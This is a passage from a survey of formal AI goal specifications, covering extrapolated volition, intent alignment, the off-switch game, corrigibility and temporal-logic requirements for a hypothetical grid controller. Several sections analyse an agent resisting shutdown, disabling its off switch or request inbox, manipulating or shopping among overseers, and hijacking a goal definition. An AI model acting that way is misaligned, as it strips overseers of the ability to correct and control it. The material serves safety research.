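These definitions can be exact without deliberation reaching a stable conclusion. Christiano's process could return a number even if the person inside it had gone insane. Stability matters for validating the definitions, because people have little reason to accept a verdict that would have been different if the deliberators had stopped a year earlier.

Readers of Christiano's post found several ways his proposal could go wrong. Someone shut away for a century to answer a moral question might answer out of spite. An early decision about what surroundings to build could shape every later one, and a person with an unlimited computer could settle into a life of pleasure and never finish. Christiano replied that the person could avoid loneliness by building good surroundings and company, but he added that someone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful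 computer would realise they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are partly selfish, as another reader suggested, the simulated people might tell the AI to serve them instead of the living.

Yudkowsky expects some divergence. He proposes that the AI keep options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, and shut down in a way everyone can see if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. This is a reasonable fallback for decisions that can wait, but a controller without enough electricity for every district can't keep every option open, because it has to cut off at least one of them.

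Some people might not want to reflect. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that moral views depend heavily on people's surroundings and contests for status, which lead many to want their views to stay fixed. Yudkowsky would extrapolate people's views only in ways they would wish, so for these people the extrapolation might return little more than their present opinions.

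### The choice of starting point

Someone has to choose whose minds to extrapolate. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. He rejects extrapolating each person separately, partly because an infant extrapolated by its own wishes might never become an ordinary adult. He also thinks the choice would be irreversible, because separate processes could not create a collective one, while a collective process could still decide to give everyone their own. He accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final arrangements, as long as each is a good place to live. That seems too relaxed for a specification, since the process was supposed to define what "good" means.

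Yudkowsky's best argument that opponents could agree on this goal imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American programmer to do in their place. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate what he would want together with the rest of the world. Since they would want an enemy to follow this advice, they should follow it too. The argument gives cautious opponents a reason to prefer extrapolation to their own principles, but it doesn't tell them which method of extrapolation to use, and they could fight over that.

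Christiano's definition and QACI start from a single person, whom the designer picks. *The formal goal is a pointer* asks how Orthogonal would make sure that this person has the right values, since many people may not. The designer also picks the wording of the question, the length of the interval, and the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple. None of the proposals includes a proof that other choices would give much the same result.

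Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome as a final check and answer yes or no. He was wary of the idea because a judge from the present might veto moral progress, just as an American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000.

### Hypotheses that someone else controls

All these definitions depend on the AI identifying the right person or file, and other agents could interfere with that. A civilisation with enormous computing power could make copies of the QACI question file and follow each with its own answer. If those copies got most of the weight, that civilisation would determine the AI's goal. Leake and Persson have several defences. Their formula keeps only the best-weighted matches for each pair of programs, which is meant to favour the original file over later forgeries, and the slow signature means that forging answers takes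 a lot of computation. The formula must also locate two large files of observations, the first made before the question and the second after it. Leake and Persson still worry about hijacked simulations and are unsure whether having the answer score whole worlds instead of actions would help. Kosoy's hypotheses describe the world from outside, with no special place for the AI's own observations, partly so that simulating the AI gives another agent no advantage.

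In Christiano's scheme the AI might also manipulate the deliberators. They may have to simulate it to judge it, and it could then try to steer them towards a U that is easy to raise. One reply was that the deliberation takes no outside input, so the deliberators should treat the AI like any other dangerous program and not run it until they know how to do so safely.

*an argument against indirect normativity* reports another objection, which Christiano agreed was serious, but does not spell it out. The objection involves "basilisks", a topic then forbidden on LessWrong, in which an AI threatens people just for reasoning about it. Much of the discussion concerns blackmail, since an agent that can predict how another reasons can threaten it without meeting it. One commenter said that many kinds of AI share this weakness and that nobody yet knew how to design an agent that is never worth blackmailing.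 Another pointed out that the deliberators can notice any danger that we can, and can refuse to bargain until they are ready. The strength of this reply depends on how careful they are in their first hours with an unlimited computer.

### Acting on a definition nobody can compute

A search through all possible programs never ends, and no real computer has unlimited memory, so no machine could evaluate these definitions exactly. Their defenders say it doesn't have to, just as a chess player can know that being a queen ahead usually wins without calculating every continuation. Christiano argues similarly that an AI that can follow any reasoning people can will expect U to be low if it tortures people, since we expect that too.

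The best reply in the discussion uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from some data and practically impossible to reverse. It replaces the brain recordings in Christiano's definition with their hash and adds an unlimited search for the recordings that match it. The new definition picks out the same U. We can still say that torture would score badly, because we know whose brain was recorded, but an AI that has only the formula cannot. So two definitions can specify the same goal even if an AI can use only one of them. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic wondered what it could ask when nobody has formalised "torture". QACI partly meets the objection, because its observation files give the AI a lot of information about the world it is in.

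A system also has to act before it understands its goal. One commenter feared that Christiano's AI might consume the universe's resources to work out what U is. Another thought the AI could see that it should take control without destroying anything, and worried more that it would achieve nothing at all with realistic computing power. *The formal goal is a pointer* raises the same question about QACI, namely how the AI will avoid a catastrophic mistake before it is clever enough to understand its goal.

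The difficulty is worse for a proof than for an AI that guesses. If the specification were "U is at least 0.9", the verifier could prove this bound only by proving something about the result of an unlimited deliberation by a model of a human brain. None of the four proposals provides such a bound.

### Work since 2022

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's proposals were essays, and neither grew into a lasting research programme. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that coherent extrapolated volition was far too complex for a first attempt at advanced AI, and Christiano turned to methods that rely on living overseers. Leake and Persson published the QACI mathematics in 2023, and *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* collects the related posts, but public signs of work on QACI in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Kosoy, however, was still publishing in 2025 on the learning theory beneath PreDCA, which she has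 renamed "physicalist superimitation". That theory concerns how an agent can learn when it can't assign exact probabilities to its hypotheses.

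## Stating "do what the overseers intend"

The definitions in the last section replace the overseers with idealised versions. Paul Christiano, who wrote one of those definitions, later adopted a goal that refers to the overseers as they are. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he calls a system *intent aligned* if it is trying to do what people want it to do. To turn this into a specification, someone has to define both "trying" and "what people want".

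### Two readings of "what they want"

Suppose the grid operators want a hospital to keep its power during a shortage. The controller is trying to please them, but it wrongly concludes that they would rather protect a steelworks and cuts off the hospital. Whether it was trying to do what they wanted depends on how we read "what they wanted". On what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, the phrase is a description, and the controller was trying to do whatever fits it but was mistaken about what that was. On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the particular thing they wanted, power for the hospital, and the controller was not trying to provide that.

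Christiano means the *de dicto* reading. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who works hard for an employer but sometimes misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect. Such an AI would ask about important decisions and accept correction, so its mistakes are less likely to be disastrous than those of a system with other aims.

A proof of *de dicto* alignment would cover only the controller's motives, so the hospital could still lose its supply. A proof of *de re* alignment would protect the hospital, but it needs a list of what the operators want. Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise and thinks "what they want" is even harder to pin down than "trying". Critics add that his definition treats some urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting them from manipulation by other AIs, as matters of competence.

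### Formal definitions of intention

Causal models can make "trying" more precise. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by the causal models it considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility function. Roughly, the agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that thing. Formally, the agent intends to affect a set of variables if some alternative action would be at least as good when those variables are held at the values its own action would give them, and if holding only some of them fixed would not be enough to make this true.

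Suppose an operator disconnects the steelworks so that the hospital keeps its supply, and a batch of steel spoils. If the hospital were sure to keep its supply anyway, she would leave the steelworks connected, so she intended to affect the hospital's supply. If the steel were sure to spoil anyway, she would still disconnect the steelworks, so the spoiled steel was a side effect.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the further step from affecting a variable to intending a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. Take an algorithm that recommends videos and scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. By their definition, it intends people to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead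 say that an agent with policy π intends to cause outcomes Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at the values π would give it]

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances will do. They prove that an agent can then intend only outcomes that, in its own causal model, its decision brings about.

They also suggest testing for intention by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes, which requires no access to its beliefs or utility function. In earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it did not intend to collect the coin. The test can mislead with language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when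 the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but more likely the added sentence drew attention to the explosive.

A specification that refers to the operators' intentions needs the same ingredients for each operator:

- *Her causal model, including its errors.* If she opens a breaker without knowing that it feeds a clinic, she did not intend to cut off the clinic.
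- *Her utility function*, which is the object that the designer could not write down in the first place.
- *A set of alternatives to compare her action with.* Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Compared with every alternative, he intends to support only the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both.

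The behavioural test would avoid the first two, but it matches the belief-based definition only for an agent that responds optimally to every possible change in its circumstances. Operators don't respond that way, and nobody can find out what they would have done by rerunning a storm with the hospital's supply guaranteed.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

A designer can instead give the AI the goal of serving the overseers' preferences and leave it to find out what they are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as a game between a human H and a robot R:

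M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the two players' actions, and T gives the probability of each next state. The reward function R depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ from the set Θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human observes θ.

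This is close to a formal version of the *de dicto* reading, since the robot pursues whatever θ makes valuable even before it knows what θ is. It differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that adopted the inferred function as its own might watch people at breakfast and learn to want coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example from the paper, the human makes two items of stationery, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that θ is below a half and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one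 of each, worth 1, to show that θ is near the middle, the robot can make 50 of each, worth 50. This works only if the robot knows what the signal means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a planning problem for a single agent, but this assumes that the players coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ.

Without such a convention, behaviour may never be enough to identify the true goal with certainty. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every optimal action under the true goal is also optimal under another goal, then seeing the human take one of these actions leaves the robot's confidence in the true goal below 1, even if the human never errs.

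### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when an agent would let people switch it off. The agent aims to maximise the human's utility, which it does not know for certain. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

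Suppose the grid controller is considering rerouting power, which would be worth +1 to the operators with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1

If the controller waits, and the operators always judge correctly, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7. If they judge wrongly a fifth of the time, waiting is worth

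0.7 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.44

which is still better than acting. The picture changes as the controller becomes more confident:

| Chance that rerouting is good | Act at once | Wait for operators who err a fifth of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

With these operators, the controller waits only while the chance is between one third and eight ninths. If the chance is lower, the controller does best to switch itself off, and if it is higher, the controller does best to override the operators.

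The general theorem assumes a human who allows the action exactly when it is good for them. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

where U is the action's utility. In the example this is the smaller of 0.7 and 0.6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. An agent that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so waiting is best for it only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human signals their preferences and the robot estimates their utilities. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

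Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This human lets the action go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. They accept that an agent should sometimes override such a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making every agent very uncertain doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent with too little confidence in its judgements is of little use.

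### When the uncertainty runs out

An agent's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. In the basic game, the agent can learn only from the human's decision about the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as a limitation. Suppose the controller could also disable its switch, study years of control-room records until it knew whether rerouting was good, and then act only if it was. This plan is worth 0.7, compared with 0.44 for waiting, so the controller would disable the switch.

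Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* generalises the point. Once an agent has learned everything it can about its goal, it has no reason to defer. An agent that expects this may resist shutdown now so that it has time to learn. Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve does not help. If the agent can learn nothing about its goal from the operators' behaviour, it has no reason to defer to them and will maximise the average of the goals it considers possible.

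None of this would matter if the agent ended up with the right goal, but it may not. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. It is willing to learn, but every hypothesis it considers is wrong.

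*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have this effect. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In one game in ten, a sign error makes the AI value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. Since that is always at least 2, the AI takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, and has no reason to follow a shutdown instruction. If θ is 1, people then lose 50. This happens in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 across all games, and no game can yield more than 2. If the programmers hard-code obedience, people can get an average of 0.9, unless the AI can avoid the state in which the instruction takes effect.

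Defenders reply that these failures come from the agent's initial beliefs, and that bad initial beliefs would harm almost any design. If the true goal is among the agent's hypotheses and it interprets human behaviour correctly, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown is bad for people by their own standards. Arbital agrees that good enough initial beliefs would solve the problem, but says that nobody has proposed any that survived scrutiny. Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and that research on human decision-making could improve the agent's beliefs in the meantime. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override leaves an agent with a settled goal worse off. It calls uncertainty about the goal the strongest reply to its case, but says the reply works only if that uncertainty is well calibrated and the agent sees human interventions as sensible. Neth (2025),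 in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the further assumptions that agents value learning and that those that do can be sure of learning what people really prefer.

Carey's objection is the most serious one for a guarantee. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes that they have not.

### Defining corrigibility directly

A designer could instead specify the acceptance of correction itself, whatever the agent believes about its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Their criteria for a system with a shutdown button are that it:

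1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. does not try to prevent people from pressing it;
3. does not try to get it pressed;
4. builds only successors and sub-agents that also obey it;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

One way to attempt this is utility indifference, which gives the agent a normal utility function U_X and, once someone presses the button, a shutdown function U_Y. To stop it preferring either, the designers add a bonus to U_Y:

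bonus = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

If running normally is worth 10 and the best safe shutdown is worth 3, the bonus is 7, and the agent expects 10 either way. Arbital's *Utility indifference* aims for an agent that preserves the switch and neither prevents nor causes its use, but the article now describes this version as flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. U_Y enters the bonus with a minus sign, so the compensation is larger when the best available shutdown is worse.

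Indifference is also fragile. Carey points out that an agent might find another use for the button's hardware. If dismantling the button raised the agent's utility from 10 to 10.01, the agent would dismantle it. If the designers kept the agent exactly indifferent in all circumstances, its choice would often be undefined, and a rule to defer to people in those cases would make it defer all the time. *Corrigibility* concludes that no proposal has met all the criteria. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, its results are direct consequences of maximising expected utility.

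That has led some researchers to give up one of the usual assumptions. *The shutdown problem* proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which a gain as small as the 0.01 above might not sway. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI that aims to be shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button, for instance by threatening a blackout. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

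Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), put part of the burden on the human. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions, which Nayebi, whose own proposal follows, restates like this:

- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever the human asks.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks whenever they expect to be better off without the system's action, given what they have seen.
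- *Caution*: shutting down at once would not leave people worse off on average.

Together these imply that the human does not lose on average by using the system. Obedience and vigilance do not stop a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable, but caution does. For example, if a grid controller let the backup control room fall into disrepair, a vigilant operator might never find it worthwhile to switch the controller off.

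### Five ordered values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to get corrigibility from the agent's utility function, as a weighted sum of five terms:

| Value | What the agent gains or loses by |
| --- | --- |
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting; −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works |
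| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells people is true of the world and its observations; −1 otherwise |
| Caution | A penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals is |
| Usefulness | The ordinary value of the task, between −B and B |

The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the table, with gaps large enough that no gain in usefulness can pay for a loss of safety. One condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

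Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the condition when B is 1. Waiting then scores 20 more than acting alone on deference, while acting can gain at most 19 on truthfulness, caution and usefulness combined. For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues its task. Unlike the off-switch theorem, this result doesn't require the agent to be uncertain or the human to be particularly competent. The total is still a single number, but its largest terms reward the agent's conduct regardless of the state of the grid.

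The drawback is that the agent never acts without approval. That might suit a planner that proposes tomorrow's schedule, but a controller that has to respond within seconds could act only as fast as the operator approved its actions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible, and adds vigilance and caution, taken from Carey and Everitt, to guarantee benefit.

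The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Nayebi's theorem allows for errors in learning the five values and in planning, but its assumptions are hard to meet. Each safety margin has to exceed 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ and γ is the weight the agent gives each round relative to the one before. The smallest margin is less than α₄, and α₄ is less than a quarter of B_max, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth. Even then, the bound on the chance of failure includes a factor that grows with every round. With γ at 0.1, this factor passes a billion after ten rounds, so the errors have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

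The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds also requires the task's expected usefulness to be at least B in every safe history. Since usefulness cannot exceed B, expected usefulness must always equal B, and the theorem's formula then allows no error. Nayebi's case for corrigibility therefore depends mainly on the single-round result.

### Overseers who disagree, err or fall for manipulation

All these definitions refer to one human, but a control room has several people, and they have managers, a regulator and millions of customers. The definitions also differ in how they treat a human who has poor judgement or has come under the system's influence.

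| Definition | Overseers disagree | Overseers are mistaken | The system manipulates them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal intention | Each operator has her own intentions, and no rule combines them | Intentions follow false beliefs | An intention that the system planted counts like any other |
| Cooperative game and off switch | Left as future work | The human knows what they want; errors are random and rarer when more is at stake | θ never changes, so the model cannot represent a change in what people want |
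| Shutdown instructability | One person's request decides | Vigilance assumes nobody misses a necessary shutdown | Covers shutdown, but not people's moods, preferences or other instructions |
| Nayebi's five values | One person's approval is enough | The agent carries out mistakes that people approve | Forbids false statements but allows selective true ones |

Disagreement between overseers can let an agent manipulate them. If one operator tends to approve risky plans and another tends to refuse them, an agent that needs a single approval could take its proposals to the first, without lying or acting before it had permission. The designers could require both operators to agree, but then either could block an urgent repair, so the designers would need a rule for emergencies and a definition of an emergency.

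Mistakes that operators share are worse than random ones. If a faulty display falsely shows everyone that a line is overloaded, they will all want to switch off a controller that is keeping the hospital supplied. In the off-switch game's model of human error, a unanimous decision with so much at stake would be strong evidence that the controller was wrong, so it would let them switch it off. An agent that trusted its own sensors might keep the hospital running, but it would also override operators who had noticed a fault in those sensors.

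## Temporal logic and the meaning of its basic terms

The definitions so far describe what people want or what an agent is trying to do. Engineers who verify computer chips and control software usually describe only which events must or must not happen, and in what order. They write these requirements in temporal logic. The best-known version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for this purpose in 1977.

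LTL treats the life of a system as an endless sequence of moments. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements such as "there is a blackout" that are true or false at each moment. In the grammar that Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, set out, formulas join these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with four temporal operators:

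| Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| X a | a is true at the next moment |
| G a | a is always true, from now on |
| F a | a is true now or at some later moment |
| a U b | a stays true until b becomes true, and b does become true |

Engineers also write a → b, "if a then b", as shorthand for ¬a ∨ b. Three requirements for the grid controller then take a line each:

- *There is never a blackout*: G ¬blackout
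- *Every operator request eventually gets an answer*: G (request → F answered)
- *A halt order stops the system at the next step*: G (halt → X stopped)

The formulas match the English less closely than they seem to. The request formula lets the controller answer after a century, and one answer covers every earlier request. The halt formula requires the controller to be stopped for a single step, after which it may start again. A designer could write G (halt → X (stopped U released)), so that the controller stays off until the operators release it. But U requires the release to come. If the operators decided to keep the controller off for good, they would make the formula false, so a controller built to satisfy it would have a reason to get itself released. The designer has to allow for permanent shutdown as well:

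G (halt → X ((stopped U released) ∨ G stopped))

LTL has no clock and can express time only as a number of steps. As Yang and colleagues note, "a holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so that G (request → F[0,60] answered) requires an answer within 60 seconds.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property means that nothing bad ever happens. Any violation becomes certain at some point in time, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The blackout and halt formulas are safety properties. A *liveness* property means that something good eventually happens. No finite record can prove a violation, because the good thing might still happen. The request formula is a liveness property, so even after waiting ten years for an answer, operators cannot show that the controller has violated it. Adding a 60-second limit makes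 it a safety property, and a simple monitor can then report a violation at the sixty-first second.

If a specification contains only safety properties, a system can often satisfy it without doing anything useful. For example, a controller that is permanently switched off obeys every halt order. Designers therefore add liveness properties, or safety properties with deadlines, to require the system to do its job.

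### Computing the probability

To use a formula as the specification ψ in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier needs the probability that the system satisfies it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the first two steps of the usual procedure. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the sequence of events and stores only the information relevant to the formula. The program then combines the automaton with the world model, so that each combined state records the state of both. The verifier can then calculate the probability from the combined system.

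The automaton for the request formula needs two states, "nothing owed" and "answer owed". The system satisfies the formula if the automaton keeps coming back to "nothing owed", without end. Suppose that when no request is waiting, one arrives each minute with probability 0.1. While one is waiting, the controller answers it with probability 0.9 each minute, leaves it waiting with probability 0.099, and crashes with probability 0.001. If x is the probability that a waiting request ever gets an answer, then

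x = 0.9 + 0.099x

so x is about 0.9989, and roughly one request in 900 ends in a crash. Requests never stop arriving, so sooner or later one of them will, and the probability of satisfying the formula for ever is 0.

Now suppose that after a crash there is some chance each minute that an engineer restarts the controller, which then deals with the waiting request. The automaton always gets back to "nothing owed", so the probability becomes 1, even if a restart takes a thousand years on average. Over an endless future, the result depends only on whether the chance of a restart is above zero.

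### Why the horizon matters

The blackout formula has the same feature. If the risk of a blackout is 0.001 each day, the probability of none in a year is

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69

If a controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each day, the probability that it never fails is about 0.03 over ten years and 0 over an endless future. The probability over an endless future is also 0 for a controller with a daily risk of one in a billion, so "never" without a time limit does not distinguish a good controller from a terrible one. A one-year limit does, and a designer who wanted a 0.9999 probability of no failure in that year would need a daily risk of about one in 3.65 million.

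The limit then becomes part of the goal. A controller that has to avoid blackouts for one year can meet its goal while skipping maintenance needed to prevent a blackout in the thirteenth month. Longer limits reduce this problem but require a world model that stays accurate for longer.

### Learning to satisfy a formula

Many controllers learn by trial and error in environments with unknown probabilities. Researchers would like such learning to have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a certain number of trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the size of the model, but not on the unknown probabilities.

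Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula can have this guarantee only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. None of the three grid formulas qualifies. Their simplest example has a starting state and two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p at each try, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which is which. After N tries, the chance that it has seen anything happen is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, ten thousand tries reveal something about 1% of the time, and in the other 99% the agent can only guess. Choosing correctly with probability 1 − δ takes at least

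log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

tries. For δ = 0.05 that is about 2,300 tries when p is 0.001 and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Whatever number the designer settles on, some smaller p defeats it. The same limit showed up when Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms, which needed many more samples as they reduced p from 0.1 to 0.001.

Alur and colleagues prove the corresponding result for safety formulas and trace it to a lack of robustness. In their example, one action is certain to keep the agent safe. If the agent's model wrongly gives that action a tiny chance of failure, the policy that is best under the model is certain to fail in reality. The usual reward functions, which give later rewards less weight, don't have this weakness, because a small enough error in the model reduces the agent's reward only slightly.

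There are several ways round these results, each with a price:

- *Set a time limit.* "No blackout in the next 365 days" is learnable, though the designer has to accept the limit.
- *Know something about the surroundings.* If engineers can state the smallest probability that matters, they can work out how many trials are enough.
- *Accept a best effort.* The algorithm reports how close to the best policy it got, and the answer may be "not at all".
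- *Change the meaning of the operators*, for instance by giving later moments less weight.

Later work has slightly widened the range of objectives known to be learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves learnability for objectives whose value a computer can estimate to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial sequence of events. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm for LTL in general, but by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, its guarantee must depend on some property of the environment besides its size.

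These theorems do not affect a verifier that already has a correct world model. But someone has to estimate that model's probabilities, and for rare events on a grid they face the same shortage of evidence as the learning agent.

### An agent that disables the request channel

The formulas give "always" and "eventually" exact meanings but don't define "blackout" or "request". A labelling function does that by listing the propositions that are true in each state of the world model. Someone has to write this function, and any mistake in it carries over to the guarantee even if the proof is valid.

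Suppose the label "request" is true when a message from an operator arrives in the controller's inbox. If the controller disables the inbox, "request" is never true again. Since a → b is shorthand for ¬a ∨ b, the request formula then holds at every moment, even though nobody receives an answer. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*, meaning that the system meets the specification only because the condition that would test it never arises. In the earlier example, a controller that leaves its inbox on and is never restarted will eventually crash and leave a request unanswered, so over an endless future it scores 0. A controller that disables the inbox scores exactly 1, so a search for the best policy will choose it. The halt formula has the same loophole, with worse consequences.

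A verifier can detect the case where no request ever occurs by also checking G ¬request. If that formula is true in the model, the request formula holds trivially. But this check misses a controller that blocks nine requests out of ten. The designer could add the formula G channel_open, and would then have to define "open" to exclude a channel that loses most messages.

Defining "request" by what the operator does, such as pressing a key, is better because blocking the message then leaves the request unanswered and violates the formula. The world model must then include the operators and their keyboards. A controller could still satisfy the formula by making its answers so tiresome that operators stop asking.

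### Learned classifiers as propositions

Some labels are easy to write, such as "the frequency is below 49.5 hertz". For others, such as "emergency", a designer may have to train a neural network on examples and use its output as the label. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications of this kind at level 4 of their scale.

The proof then concerns the network's output. Suppose the network misses one emergency in a hundred, and the grid has 200 emergencies a year. A verifier could prove with certainty that the controller responds within a minute to every emergency the network detects, and about two emergencies a year would still get no response. This estimate assumes that the misses are unrelated to what the controller does. But a controller that searches widely for easy ways to satisfy the formula will tend to find plans whose emergencies the network fails to recognise, because those require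 no response.

Errors can also come from mismatched definitions. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, describe how a driving system might keep too little distance from rail vehicles because an engineer trained its perception on a narrower set of vehicles than the lawyers had in mind. The network could still be perfectly accurate by the engineer's definition. The congruence problem is their name for the general difficulty of getting lawyers, engineers and the finished system to apply a word such as "vehicle" to the same things.

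### Traffic law as a test case

Traffic law is a good test of how much of an informal code people can express in temporal logic. It is far narrower than "benefit humanity", courts have interpreted it for decades, and carmakers have a strong reason to formalise it. But Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues observe in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that traffic rules seldom have the detail an engineer would expect.

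Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, worked on the rules for German motorways. They collected the relevant passages of the traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, restated each rule in precise German or English that lawyers could check, defined the propositions, and only then wrote formulas in metric temporal logic. A later paper, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did the same for intersections. The formulas themselves are fairly short. Much of the interpretation is in the propositions, where the researchers had to replace words with numbers:

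| Idea in the law | What the formulas use |
| --- | --- |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each doing 10 km/h or less |
| Passing on the right only slightly faster than a queue | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | Driving at least 54 km/h below the speed the road allows |
| Endangering another vehicle at an intersection | Making a vehicle up to 15 metres behind brake, or crossing its path less than a second ahead of it |

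Small differences in these numbers matter. The safe-distance formula assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which gives about 11 metres for two vehicles at 108 km/h. A reaction time of one second would give about 32 metres.

The researchers tested the motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. It is quite possible that most drivers break the law within a few seconds of filming, but the formulas may instead be stricter than a court would be, and the recordings alone are not enough to tell which.

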